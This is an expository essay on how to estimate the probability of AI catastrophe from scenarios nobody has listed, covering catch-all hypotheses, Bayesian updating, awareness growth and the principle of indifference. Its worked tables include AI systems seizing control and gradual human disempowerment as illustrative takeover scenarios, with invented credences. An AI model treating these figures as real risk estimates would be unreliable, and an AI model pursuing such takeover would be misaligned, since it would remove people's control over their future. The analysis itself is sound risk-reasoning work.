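# How to assign credence to AI catastrophe scenarios nobody has yet specified

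## What the question asks and the probability needed to answer it

Estimates of the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe often start from a list. An analyst writes down the ways it could happen, gives each a probability, and adds the probabilities up. Material for such lists is plentiful. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace pathways that begin with autonomous systems pursuing the wrong objectives, harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment, though they decline to estimate a probability of extinction. Nobody thinks the list is complete, so an analyst who wants a total also has to include a probability for whatever is missing, which is hard to estimate. Leaving it out amounts to estimating it at zero.

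"AI catastrophe" here means that AI causes human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the irreversible collapse of civilization as a separate endpoint from extinction and permanent disempowerment. Here, such a collapse counts only if it comes with extinction or a permanent loss of control. A disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people but leaves the survivors in charge of their future does not count.

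### Credence, evidence and partitions

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a short book on reasoning with an incomplete view of the possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson use a stylized case from the history of Australian pest control. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and wonders whether a certain moth would eat it if released. Suppose she is 90 percent confident that it would. Her credence, or degree of belief, is then 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the standard view, rational credences must obey the rules of probability, so she must assign 0.1 to the possibility that the moth would not eat the cactus.

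One defence of this view, which applies directly to incomplete lists, is that an analyst who leaves some of her confidence unassigned can be made to lose money on bets. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 that some scenario on her list will come true and 0.3 that none will, and treats those numbers as fair prices, in dollars, for bets that pay one dollar. Because she has left a tenth of her confidence unassigned, someone can buy both bets from her for 90 cents. Exactly one bet will pay out, so she hands over a dollar and loses ten cents whatever happens.

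Credences also have to respond to evidence. The conservationist's 0.9 is her prior, the credence she holds before new evidence comes in. Suppose she shuts a few moths in a cage with a cactus. She thinks moths of a kind that would eat the plant in the wild would eat it in the cage 80 percent of the time, and moths of any other kind would eat it 30 percent of the time. The caged moths ignore the cactus. To get her new credence, she uses Bayes's rule, multiplying the prior by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and dividing the result by the total probability of the evidence.

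0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

So one discouraging trial takes her from 90 percent to 72 percent.

The denominator of that fraction has one term for "the moth eats the cactus" and one for "it does not". These two possibilities form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and together cover every case. Bayes's rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis in the partition. When one of those hypotheses is the catch-all, the claim that none of the hypotheses on the current list is true, the probability of the evidence under it has no obvious value, which makes the catch-all awkward to update.

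A partition can be complete and still too coarse. Steele and Stefánsson point out that the conservationist never considered that the moth might become a pest itself and eat native plants. Her two cells covered every possibility, but either could include this harm without specifying it.

### What can be missing

People describe several different gaps as "risks we haven't thought of". They call for different remedies, and it's worth prising them apart.

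A catastrophe scenario has an unspecified route when its outcome is named but no particular path to it is described. In 2023, for example, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Respondents could answer without describing how the outcome might come about, and their answers covered both familiar and unfamiliar paths.

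A different gap arises when an analyst omits a scenario that someone else has already described. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several efforts to list risks, some of which draw on the academic literature and others on horizon-scanning workshops, reported incidents or government policies. A compiler who works from past incidents will tend to miss what has never happened, and one who works from government policy will tend to miss what officials have not yet noticed. Analysts can fill this gap by reading one another's lists.

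An unconceived scenario is one that nobody has yet thought of, so no amount of reading will turn it up. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of early industrialists, who did not consider a global greenhouse effect because the idea was well beyond their scientific understanding. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central difficulty in assessing the most advanced AI. They sort catastrophic events into the unimagined, the imagined that have not yet occurred, and the already observed. They propose that teams keep writing detailed scenarios for insurance underwriters to price, so that events move out of the unimagined group. If the proposal works, that group will shrink, but we still might not know how much remains in it.

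The last line of the analyst's sum should cover both scenarios missing from her own list and scenarios missing from everyone's. It should not include an estimate of the outcome's probability that leaves the route unspecified, because that estimate already covers the routes she has listed. If she added the researchers' 5 percent to her total, she would count those routes twice.

### The two factors

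Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the scenarios on the list, good ones as well as bad, described so that no future matches two of them. Let R be the claim that the future matches none of them, and let C be AI catastrophe. The scenarios and R then form a partition, and the law of total probability, which lets one split a credence across the cells of a partition and add up the pieces, gives

P(C) = [P(C and S₁) + P(C and S₂) + …] + P(R) × P(C given R)

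The bracketed term is the risk from listed scenarios. The product after it is the residual credence, which is the credence in AI catastrophe from unlisted scenarios. It multiplies the probability that the future matches no listed scenario by the probability that such a future is catastrophic.

| How the future goes | Credence | Credence in catastrophe if it goes that way | Contribution to P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
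| AI systems with the wrong objectives seize control | 0.03 | 1 | 0.030 |
| Someone uses AI to design and release a pandemic virus | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Institutions hand decisions over to AI bit by bit | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| AI spreads widely and people keep control of it | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| R: none of these | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

The listed scenarios contribute 6 percent and the unlisted ones 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 percent, for a total of 7.5 percent.

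A high probability that the future falls outside the list, P(R), does not by itself make the risk of unlisted catastrophe large. An analyst who puts P(R) at 0.9 and P(C given R) at 0.001 has a residual credence of 0.09 percent. Another who puts P(R) at only 0.05, but thinks half of all unlisted futures would be catastrophic, has a residual credence of 2.5 percent. Unforeseen futures include unforeseen rescues and many outcomes that are merely strange. An argument that people are bad at predicting the future therefore bears on P(R), but estimating the risk of catastrophe also requires an argument about P(C given R).

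P(R) depends on the analyst's list as well as on the future. If the analyst deletes the fourth row of the table, the benign one, its futures move into R and P(R) rises from 0.30 to 0.82. None of those futures is catastrophic, so the residual credence stays at 1.5 percent and P(C given R) falls from 5 percent to about 1.8 percent. A list of only disasters therefore always leaves P(R) large, unless those disasters are themselves very probable. Because both factors depend on the list, quoting either one without it is close to meaningless.

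The identity also gives the residual credence by subtraction. Someone who has estimated P(C) without relying on the list can subtract the probability of the listed scenarios from that total. If the total is 7.5 percent and the listed scenarios account for 6 percent, the residual credence is 1.5 percent. Estimates of an outcome that don't specify how it comes about can be useful here, provided that they really are independent of the list.

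All of this requires scenarios that do not overlap, but those on real lists usually do. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be over five years. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that, if nobody acted to reduce the risks, the experts thought 18 of them were each more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. "Catastrophic" here starts at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far below AI catastrophe. The 18 probabilities add up to more than 180 percent, which is possible because several of the outcomes can happen together, and adding the probabilities counts those joint cases more than once. With just two risks at 10 percent each, the chance of at least one is 20 percent if they never occur together, 19 percent if they are independent and 10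 percent if they always coincide. To turn the 24 risks into a partition, an analyst would need either a cell for every combination, nearly 17 million in all, or a cruder rule that puts each possible future under a single heading.

A more basic objection is that R has no probability at all. Carpenter and colleagues argue that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when nobody can enumerate the outcomes, since events must be describable before anyone can measure them. This seems too strong as an objection to the formula. In the framework that Steele and Stefánsson set out, anyone with credences about some propositions also has credences about their negations and combinations. R is the negation of "one of the listed scenarios comes true", and an analyst can state it without describing any future that falls under it. If she gives the listed scenarios a combined probability of 0.7,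 she has given R the other 0.3. The objection has more force against P(C given R), because the listed credences are compatible with any value of it from 0 to 1. Someone who finds no ground for choosing one value might reasonably report a lower and an upper probability instead.

### Why the line is at 1 percent

Unless the analyst is certain that her list is complete, or that every unlisted future is safe, both factors are positive and so is their product, the residual credence. But a positive credence can be as low as one in a billion. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade, a phrase that fits both a one-in-ten chance and a chance so small that nobody would act on it.

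"Nonnegligible" therefore means at least 1 percent this century. The threshold is a convention, but with about eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to an expected 80 million deaths. The residual credence is P(R) times P(C given R). For it to be nonnegligible on its own, P(C given R) has to be at least 3.3 percent if P(R) is 0.3, and at least 20 percent if P(R) is 0.05. If P(R) is below 0.01, the residual credence can't reach 1 percent.

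The residual term, the probability assigned to scenarios nobody has specified, matters most to sceptics. An analyst whose listed scenarios already total 6 percent will change few plans if the residual term adds another 1.5 percentage points. For a sceptic who finds each of those scenarios far-fetched and puts their total at 0.2 percent, that term determines whether the overall probability is negligible.

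### Current estimates

Published estimates fall on both sides of the line, some very far from it. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its standing panel of experts in May and June 2026. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The paper also introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast such events. In September their median was 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The institute defines "catastrophe" as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, so its figures include disasters that fall short of AI catastrophe and exclude a loss of control that kills no one, which the models forecast separately.

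The experts' figures depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median for 2100 is 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. These conditions specify the pace of progress but not how a catastrophe would happen.

Some individuals give much higher probabilities. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. If AI killed everyone by the mid-2030s, it would also have killed a tenth of humanity by 2050, so Hubinger's estimate implies a probability of more than 10 percent for the event to which the median expert gives 2 percent. Scribner's collection ranges from Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who considers doom much less likely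 than nuclear holocaust, to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99 percent.

Part of this spread comes from the ambiguity of the word "doom". Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports his estimate as a 25 percent chance of human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standardized method exists for calculating such a figure, which also contributes to the spread. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own range is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who offers a figure is making a wild guess.

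None of these headline figures includes a separate estimate for unlisted scenarios. Each is the probability of an outcome by any route, so it covers unlisted scenarios by definition, but the forecasters may have given them a lot of weight or none. The expert panel's 5 percent by 2100 could come entirely from familiar scenarios, or 1 percent could come from those and 4 percent from everything else. The published numbers also don't show whether Hubinger and the median expert disagree about the scenarios both could describe or about the rest.

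## The catch-all hypothesis and how new scenarios change it

R, the claim that the future matches no listed scenario, has a precedent in the philosophy of science. In 1970 Abner Shimony proposed that scientists divide their credence among the hypotheses someone has seriously put forward and reserve some for a "catch-all hypothesis" covering theories nobody has proposed. R enters Bayes's rule in the same way as Shimony's catch-all and raises the same problem.

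The reason to reserve some credence for the catch-all is that a credence of zero is permanent. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, uses the example of general relativity. Physicists who had spread all their credence over older theories would have had to give Einstein's theory zero, and since Bayes's rule multiplies the prior, no observation could have raised it. Treating a list of hypotheses as exhaustive also commits a person to absurd bets. De Canson points out in *On Algebra Relativisation* that someone who can name only two film genres, thrillers and comedies, and gives a credence of 1 to the next film being one or the other should be willing to stake her life on it.

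A new theory can draw its credence from the catch-all. The philosopher John Earman described this as "shaving off" a piece of the catch-all. This does not settle how large the catch-all should be to begin with. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) reports that Shimony himself advised against giving it a number.

### The missing likelihood

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who orders five dishes and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1 percent chance of infection in a kitchen that takes the required precautions and a 20 percent chance in one that doesn't. All five tests come back positive. The probability of that is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for the careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for the careless one. If she began with equal credence in these two explanations and none in any other, she is now all but certain that the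 kitchen is careless. But a careless kitchen would produce this result only about once in 3,000 inspections, which might make her wonder whether either explanation is true.

Suppose she had kept 1 percent for the catch-all. To update it she needs its likelihood, the probability of five positives if neither hypothesis is true. Call that x. The two listed hypotheses together give the result an average probability of 0.00016, so

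P(catch-all given five positives) = 0.01x / (0.01x + 0.99 × 0.00016)

If x is 1, the catch-all rises from 1 percent to 98 percent. If x is 1/32, as it would be if every test were a coin toss, the catch-all rises to 66 percent. If x is 0.00016, it stays at 1 percent, and if x is one in a million, it falls to 0.006 percent. The inspector can't calculate x from the catch-all itself, because "neither of these" doesn't imply any particular rate of positive tests. In principle, x is an average over all the hypotheses she hasn't listed, weighted by how plausible each is, but she would have to know what they are to calculate it.

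The difficulty can't always be avoided by arguing that the known theories are so probable that the rest don't matter. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) show why with an urn example in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*. Someone tosses a fair coin up to 26 times and fills an urn with 10¹⁵ balls according to when it first lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, all the balls but one are marked A and the other is marked Z. If it happens on the second, all but one are marked B and the other is marked Z. The pattern continues through the alphabet to the 26th toss, for which every ball is marked Z. (If no toss lands heads, the process starts again.) Theory A, that heads came on the first toss, begins with a credence of about a half. Theory Z, that it first came on the 26th, begins with about 1.5 in 100 million.

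An analyst who drops the last three theories loses less than one part in a million of the probability that A is false. Then she draws a Z. On her shortened list, A's probability stays at one half, because every theory she kept made the draw equally improbable. On the full list, it falls to about 3 in 100 million, because only theory Z made the draw likely. Fitelson and Thomason print a figure ten times larger, but their own inputs give this one. They conclude that it is safe to ignore improbable or unknown theories only if at least one known theory makes the evidence reasonably probable, or if none of the ignored theories does.

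Someone with a small P(R) can therefore leave R out of her updating as long as events go roughly as she would expect under one of her scenarios. Once something happens that all of them made very unlikely, she has to include R, and for that she needs the probability of the event given R, which she doesn't have.

For the residual credence she needs two such numbers, because R has a catastrophic part and a benign part and the evidence may favour either. In the earlier table, the listed scenarios hold 70 percent of the analyst's credence, R holds 30 percent, and a twentieth of R is catastrophic. Suppose a development occurs that had a 10 percent probability under the listed scenarios. If it had a 30 percent probability under both parts of R, the residual credence rises from 1.5 to 2.8 percent. If it had a 30 percent probability under the catastrophic part and 10 percent under the benign part,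 the residual credence rises to 4.4 percent. If it had 10 percent under the catastrophic part and 30 percent under the benign part, the residual credence falls to just under 1 percent. The same news can therefore put the residual credence above or below the threshold for a nonnegligible risk, depending on likelihoods that the analyst has no obvious way to estimate.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn try to avoid needing these numbers with a proposal they call open-minded Bayesianism. Its "vocal" version uses letters in their place. Before the tests, the inspector gives the catch-all an unspecified prior τ and splits the rest equally between the two kitchen hypotheses, so each gets (1 − τ)/2. After the tests, all her credences contain τ and the unknown likelihood x, so she can't evaluate any of them. But both letters cancel when she divides her credence in one kitchen hypothesis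 by her credence in the other, so she can still calculate that a careless kitchen is now 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one.

Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would come back positive whatever was in the food. She takes this hypothesis out of the catch-all and splits τ between it and the remainder. She sets the new prior retroactively, as if she had thought of contaminated strips before ordering, and then applies the old evidence to it. If she gives it the same prior as the other two, contaminated strips end up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. The prior and likelihood of the remaining catch-all are still unspecified.

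In the "silent" version, the inspector drops the letters and states every credence on the supposition that one of her listed hypotheses is true. When the new hypothesis arrives, she gives it a credence p directly and multiplies each of the others by 1 − p. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version most of the time and switching to the vocal one only when a new hypothesis appears. They accept the drawback that the inspector learns only what to believe if one of her hypotheses is true, not what to believe outright.

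Scientists comparing theories can tolerate that drawback, but it is much more serious in an estimate of total risk. In the earlier table, catastrophic scenarios account for 6 of the 70 percentage points assigned to listed scenarios. The silent analyst therefore reports a risk of 8.6 percent, conditional on the future being one she has described, but her unconditional P(C) could be almost anything.

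The value of τ also limits the prior a new hypothesis can receive. If the inspector wants to give contaminated strips the same prior as each of the other two hypotheses, she has to take (1 − τ)/2 out of τ, which is possible only if τ was more than a third. de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, notes this limit but objects that it applies only if τ has a definite value, known or not. If it has none, it is unclear whether dividing up the catch-all restricts anything. Earman had the opposite worry, that later theories would get ever smaller shares until a new one had no real chance. Wenmackers and Romeijn answer him by leaving τ open, possibly very close to 1. That answer doesn't help an analyst who wants the catch-all to constrain her estimates, because if τ has no particular value, it doesn't limit how much probability she can give to new hypotheses.

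de Heide finds a second problem. A standard Bayesian whose list contains the true hypothesis is, with probability 1, guaranteed to converge on it as evidence accumulates. The open-minded rules lose this guarantee. People can keep proposing hypotheses made to fit whatever has already happened, and each newcomer can take credit for the old data. The remedy is to treat a new hypothesis as if it had given the old evidence the same probability that the analyst herself gave it at the time, so that it earns its advantage only from what happens next. Under that remedy the inspector would have to order more dishes before she could favour contaminated strips, which seems a little harsh on her. It seems less harsh for AI scenarios, where a writer can easily build a story around last year's news and then point to last year's news as support.

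### Reverse Bayesianism, expansion and refinement

Both open-minded rules preserve the ratios between the old hypotheses. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed this as a general norm for awareness growth, the experience of coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before, and named it reverse Bayesianism. In the form that Steele and Stefánsson give it, for any two incompatible basic propositions A and B that had positive credence,

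P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where P is the credence before awareness grows and P⁺ the credence after.

Awareness can grow in two ways, which Steele and Stefánsson illustrate with a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy a flat. She has considered that the landlord might or might not raise the rent. When she realizes that he might sell, she adds a possibility incompatible with both, which they call expansion. When she realizes that interest rates might rise, each of her existing possibilities splits in two, which they call refinement. The norm looks sensible in cases like these. If she thought noisy neighbours twice as likely as quiet ones, realizing that the landlord might sell gives her no reason to change that ratio.

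The norm fails when the new possibility bears on the comparison between the old ones. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just close friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now think an affair much less likely relative to a close friendship, and that doesn't seem irrational. A defender of the norm could say that you first become aware of the party and keep your ratios fixed, then learn something and revise them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this split because nothing happens at the second step for you to learn from. They conclude that no general rule of this kind governs awareness growth, although the ratios do stay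 fixed when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison.

AI scenarios can easily resemble the surprise party case. An analyst might treat years of peaceful, useful adoption as evidence that people will keep control of AI. If she then reads a scenario in which people lose control through just such an adoption, those years support her optimistic scenario less than she had thought, and she should lower her credence in it relative to the others.

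*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) defends a weaker rule, under which the ratio between two possibilities may change only if the evidence rules out part of one of them. A patient assigns credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to three diagnoses, A, B and C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, which he had never heard of, and that his tests exclude the second. A must stay twice as probable as B, but A's new credence depends on how much of C's 1/4 belonged to the excluded variant. It is 4/7 if the variants were equally likely, and it can range from 1/2 to 2/3. The rule lets the patient choose that split, and it likewise lets an analyst choose how to split R.

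### Credence in what one cannot describe

An analyst with a catch-all, R, never strictly needs to expand her space of possibilities, because any scenario missing from her list was already inside R and describing it only divides R more finely. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that all awareness growth works this way, and that orthodox Bayesianism, with precise credences and a fixed space of possibilities, can therefore accommodate it.

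Someone can have evidence about the catch-all without knowing what falls under it. De Canson gives the case of a person who has received a wrapped book and can think of only two things it might be, a novel or a collection of poems. If she knows that the giver loves experimental literature, she has good grounds for thinking that it is neither. De Canson uses this case to reply to the usual objection that nobody can sensibly assign a credence to a proposition whose content she can't spell out. Familiar propositions can be just as hard to assess. The same person may know what novels and poems are and have no idea which the giver would choose.

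The book case shows that a catch-all can have a well-grounded credence, but not that every catch-all does. The recipient's credence depends on what she knows about her friend. From that, she can infer that the genre is probably unfamiliar, but not whether she will enjoy the book. Similarly, evidence that the future will probably surprise us doesn't show whether the surprise will be catastrophic.

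Steele and Stefánsson are warier of catch-alls. They doubt that anyone can grasp the set of all possibilities she has missed, and they don't want to attribute a catch-all to people who don't suspect they have missed any. For people who do suspect this, they allow a "subjective catch-all", a proposition that stands for whatever the person thinks she may have left out and may later be able to describe. Analysts of AI risk generally admit that their lists are incomplete, so on either view these analysts may have a credence in R.

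A subjective credence in the catch-all can draw on experience. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone choosing between the beach and her sofa who gives sunshine a credence of 0.4, cloud 0.4, and weather she hasn't thought of 0.2. People learn that they overlook more in novel or complicated situations, and if weather she hadn't thought of had occurred on about a fifth of comparable days, 0.2 would be a reasonable choice. Kyle Stanford's induction from scientists' past failures to conceive of later theories and the statistics of unseen species are both attempts to draw firmer conclusions from records of what people have missed.

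Experience can also inform the second factor. In Steele and Stefánsson's main example, a policymaker is deciding whether to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. She might favor spraying based on all the outcomes she can describe and still refuse, because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have tended to be harmful disruptions and she expects the same here. That pattern is a reason to expect the catch-all to be bad overall, but a weaker reason to expect extinction from it, because past harmful surprises have all been much smaller than extinction.

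### A new scenario arrives

The earlier table had a row for institutions that gradually hand decisions over to AI. Suppose the analyst had drawn up her list before anyone thought of this scenario. Its 10 percent would have been part of R, making R 40 percent, and R would have contributed 3.5 percentage points to P(C) instead of 1.5. The listed scenarios would have contributed 4 points, so P(C) would still have been 7.5 percent.

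Now someone describes gradual disempowerment, in which people hand work and decisions over to AI one piece at a time until they can no longer take them back. The scenario ends in a permanent loss of control, so it counts as an AI catastrophe by definition. Handovers that people can reverse remain in R. The analyst gives the scenario a credence of 2 percent. Since her credences already added up to 1, she must take those two percentage points from her other hypotheses.

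| Where the 2 points come from | Risk from listed scenarios | Residual credence | Total P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the description | 4.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| The catastrophic part of R | 6.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| The benign part of R | 6.0% | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| All listed scenarios, in proportion | 5.9% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| Only the scenario in which people keep control | 6.0% | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| Only the scenario in which AI systems seize control | 4.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% |

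If the points come from the catastrophic part of R, the total doesn't change, because the analyst's credence in "unlisted and catastrophic" already covered gradual disempowerment before she had a name for it. Only this transfer leaves all her earlier credences intact. Wenmackers and Romeijn require the new credences to agree with the old ones wherever the old ones were defined, so a strict application of their vocal rule permits only this transfer.

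If the points come from the benign part of R, she has changed her mind about how dangerous unlisted futures are. That can be reasonable, as the surprise party shows. She might have assumed that AI could take control only by force, and the description might convince her that it could do so without force. But adding a disaster to the list is not in itself a reason to raise the total, so the increase from 7.5 to 9.5 percent depends on that change of mind, and she should be able to say what in the scenario persuaded her.

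Taking the points from the benign scenario on the list raises the total by two points, while taking them from an equally catastrophic listed scenario leaves it unchanged. If R keeps its 40 percent and everything on the list is scaled down in proportion, as the silent rule would do, the total is 9.4 percent, because most of the credence on the list was on the benign scenario.

An analyst who always follows the silent rule, reporting only the risk conditional on the future being listed, can also mislead her readers. Before gradual disempowerment was described, that figure was 4 out of 60 points, or 6.7 percent. If she moves 2 points for it from the catastrophic part of R to the list, the figure becomes 6 out of 62, or 9.7 percent. The published figure rises by nearly half, although her total credence in catastrophe hasn't changed. A series of such reports would look like growing alarm, even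 though she had only named more disasters.

### What the rules constrain

A new scenario can take only as much credence from the catastrophic part of R as the analyst had assigned to that part. If she had found gradual disempowerment 5 percent likely, the 3.5 points there would not have covered it. With her other listed scenarios unchanged, her total would have had to rise to at least 9 percent, and she would have had to conclude that her earlier residual credence was too low. This matters most for a sceptic. Suppose a sceptic puts the listed catastrophes at 0.2 percent and the unlisted ones at 0.1 percent, then reads one new scenario and finds it 1 percent likely. Her total is now at least 1 percent, and by her new estimate she had underestimated the unlisted catastrophes at least tenfold.

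Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle they call awareness reflection: a person's credence today should equal the credence she expects to have once she is more aware, provided that nothing else about her changes. Suppose she gives sunshine 0.4 now but expects to give it 0.3 after thinking of the weather she has overlooked. She will pay 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is sunny, though she expects to value that bet at 30 cents later, and a bookmaker who knows her credences can arrange a set of bets on which she is certain to lose. Similarly, someone who expects new AI scenarios, on average, to raise her P(C) from 7.5 to 8.5 percent should be at 8.5 percent already. She only has to predict how she will respond to the scenarios, not what they will contain. Many people could probably make a rough estimate from how they responded to the last few.

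None of these constraints gives an analyst a starting figure. One analyst can set P(R) at 40 percent and P(C given R) at 8.75 percent, for a residual credence of 3.5 percent. Another can agree about P(R) but set P(C given R) at 0.01 percent and get 0.004 percent. Both have credences that add up to 1, both can separate new scenarios from R without changing the total, and both can expect their credences to stay the same on average. The second has a problem only if she later judges some unlisted catastrophe to be more than 0.004 percent likely, and no rule of open-minded or reverse Bayesianism requires her to. Replacing her single figure with a set of priors on the catch-all would express her uncertainty more honestly, but she would still need a reason to include some values and leave out others.

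## Equal weights under ignorance

An analyst with no evidence about the catch-all still needs starting credences for it. One old proposal is the principle of indifference, under which she should give each of n possibilities a credence of 1/n if she has no reason to think any of them more likely than another.

People usually meet the principle through coins and dice, which are poor evidence for it. As Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, these objects land evenly because people make them that way. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, offers a better case, in which one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer. Nobody designed the town to pick its murderers evenly, yet a probability of about one in a thousand seems right for any one resident, say Mortimer P. Snodgrass. A detective who gave Snodgrass one in fifty ought to be able to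 point to something that sets him apart from his neighbours. If she can't, her number is arbitrary, because she could just as well have given it to one of them.

This is the best defence of the principle, and it's a good one for towns, because a town is already divided into people and the detective can get a full list of them. It works less well for the future, which isn't already divided into scenarios.

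### How the partition sets the answer

Suppose the analyst divides the future into two possibilities, AI catastrophe and no AI catastrophe. Equal weights give catastrophe a probability of 1/2. If she instead lists ten ways the century could go, exactly one of them catastrophic, the probability of catastrophe is 1/10. If she splits AI catastrophe into extinction and a permanent loss of control that people survive, and groups everything else into a single possibility, it is 2/3. All three are valid partitions, and her evidence is the same in each case.

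Small edits to the list also change her credence, even when she has learned nothing. If she splits the one catastrophe in her list of ten into extinction by weapons and every other kind of catastrophe, her credence in catastrophe rises from 10 to 18 percent. If she splits a benign row instead, it falls to 9 percent. She also can't keep her total credence in catastrophe fixed by taking a new disaster's credence from the catastrophic part of R, because equal weighting gives every row a full share.

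Dividing the possibilities as finely as she can doesn't help. A falling die comes to rest in some orientation, and Belrose and Pope note that equal weights over all orientations would make it as likely to balance on a corner as to lie flat. Sometimes there are several fine divisions and no obvious way to choose. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, and then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what you spread probability evenly over. It is 1/3 if you choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random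 from the whole disc.

The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope quote, tries to defend the principle by restricting it. If one variable explains another, he assigns equal weights to the possible values of the explanatory variable. That might settle the case of the die, where the throw explains the resting position. To apply this rule to AI futures, an analyst would have to know which variables explain how the future goes, and she doesn't know that for scenarios nobody has thought of.

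### When some cells are unconceived

Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, imagines someone two hundred years ago asking whether physics will be the fastest-moving science in 2023. She could consider every science she knew, and every future one she could imagine, and still miss computer science. Suppose she knew of five sciences, including physics. Equal weights give physics a probability of 1/6 if she adds one category for sciences not yet founded, and 1/25 if she adds twenty. She can't tell which number of categories is right, because she has no way to count sciences she can't yet describe.

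The same thing happens with R. The analyst's original table listed four scenarios. She might treat R as a fifth cell and, knowing nothing about its contents, split its weight evenly between catastrophic and benign. Or she might suppose that R contains some number of scenarios as specific as those four and give each the same weight as a listed one.

| How she counts | P(R) | P(C given R) | Residual credence |
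|---|---|---|---|
| R is one cell, split evenly | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| R holds 6 scenarios, 1 catastrophic | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| R holds 96 scenarios, 1 catastrophic | 96% | 1% | 1% |
| R holds 96 scenarios, 48 catastrophic | 96% | 50% | 48% |

The principle makes the weights equal but doesn't set the number of cells, so it fixes neither factor. A neutral partition would need cells of comparable specificity, and nobody can compare the specificity of a scenario they have described with that of one they haven't. Treating R as a single cell isn't neutral, because it gives all unspecified scenarios together the same weight as one specified scenario.

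### Cowen and Alexander

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued over what ignorance implies about AI risk. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen argues that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea of what they would lead to. He thinks we are no better able to predict the effects of AI. "Radical agnosticism is the correct response," he writes, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely." He considers extinction a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine.

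This is plausible as a claim about particular scenarios, and it supports a high P(R). But it doesn't follow that catastrophe is unlikely, because many "pretty unlikely" scenarios can add up. If there were fifty mutually exclusive routes to extinction, each with a credence of 1 percent, the total credence in extinction would be 50 percent.

Cowen has a better argument, about how people come to fear AI. Destruction is easier to describe than a future in which things hold together, so the longer someone reasons about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic she becomes. If he is right, lists of AI scenarios contain too many disasters, and the good futures are disproportionately the ones nobody has written down. An analyst who finds that a third of her listed scenarios are catastrophic therefore shouldn't assume that a third of the unlisted ones are. But the argument doesn't show how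 much lower P(C given R) should be. Even 5 percent would be enough for a nonnegligible residual credence if P(R) is at least 20 percent.

He also appeals to history, arguing that fire and the printing press brought terrible things but still left people better off. Steele and Stefánsson's policymaker took a more pessimistic view of past unforeseen effects, but humanity survived them on either view.

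Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of inferring from "we have no idea what will happen" that things will be fine. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what the ship will do.

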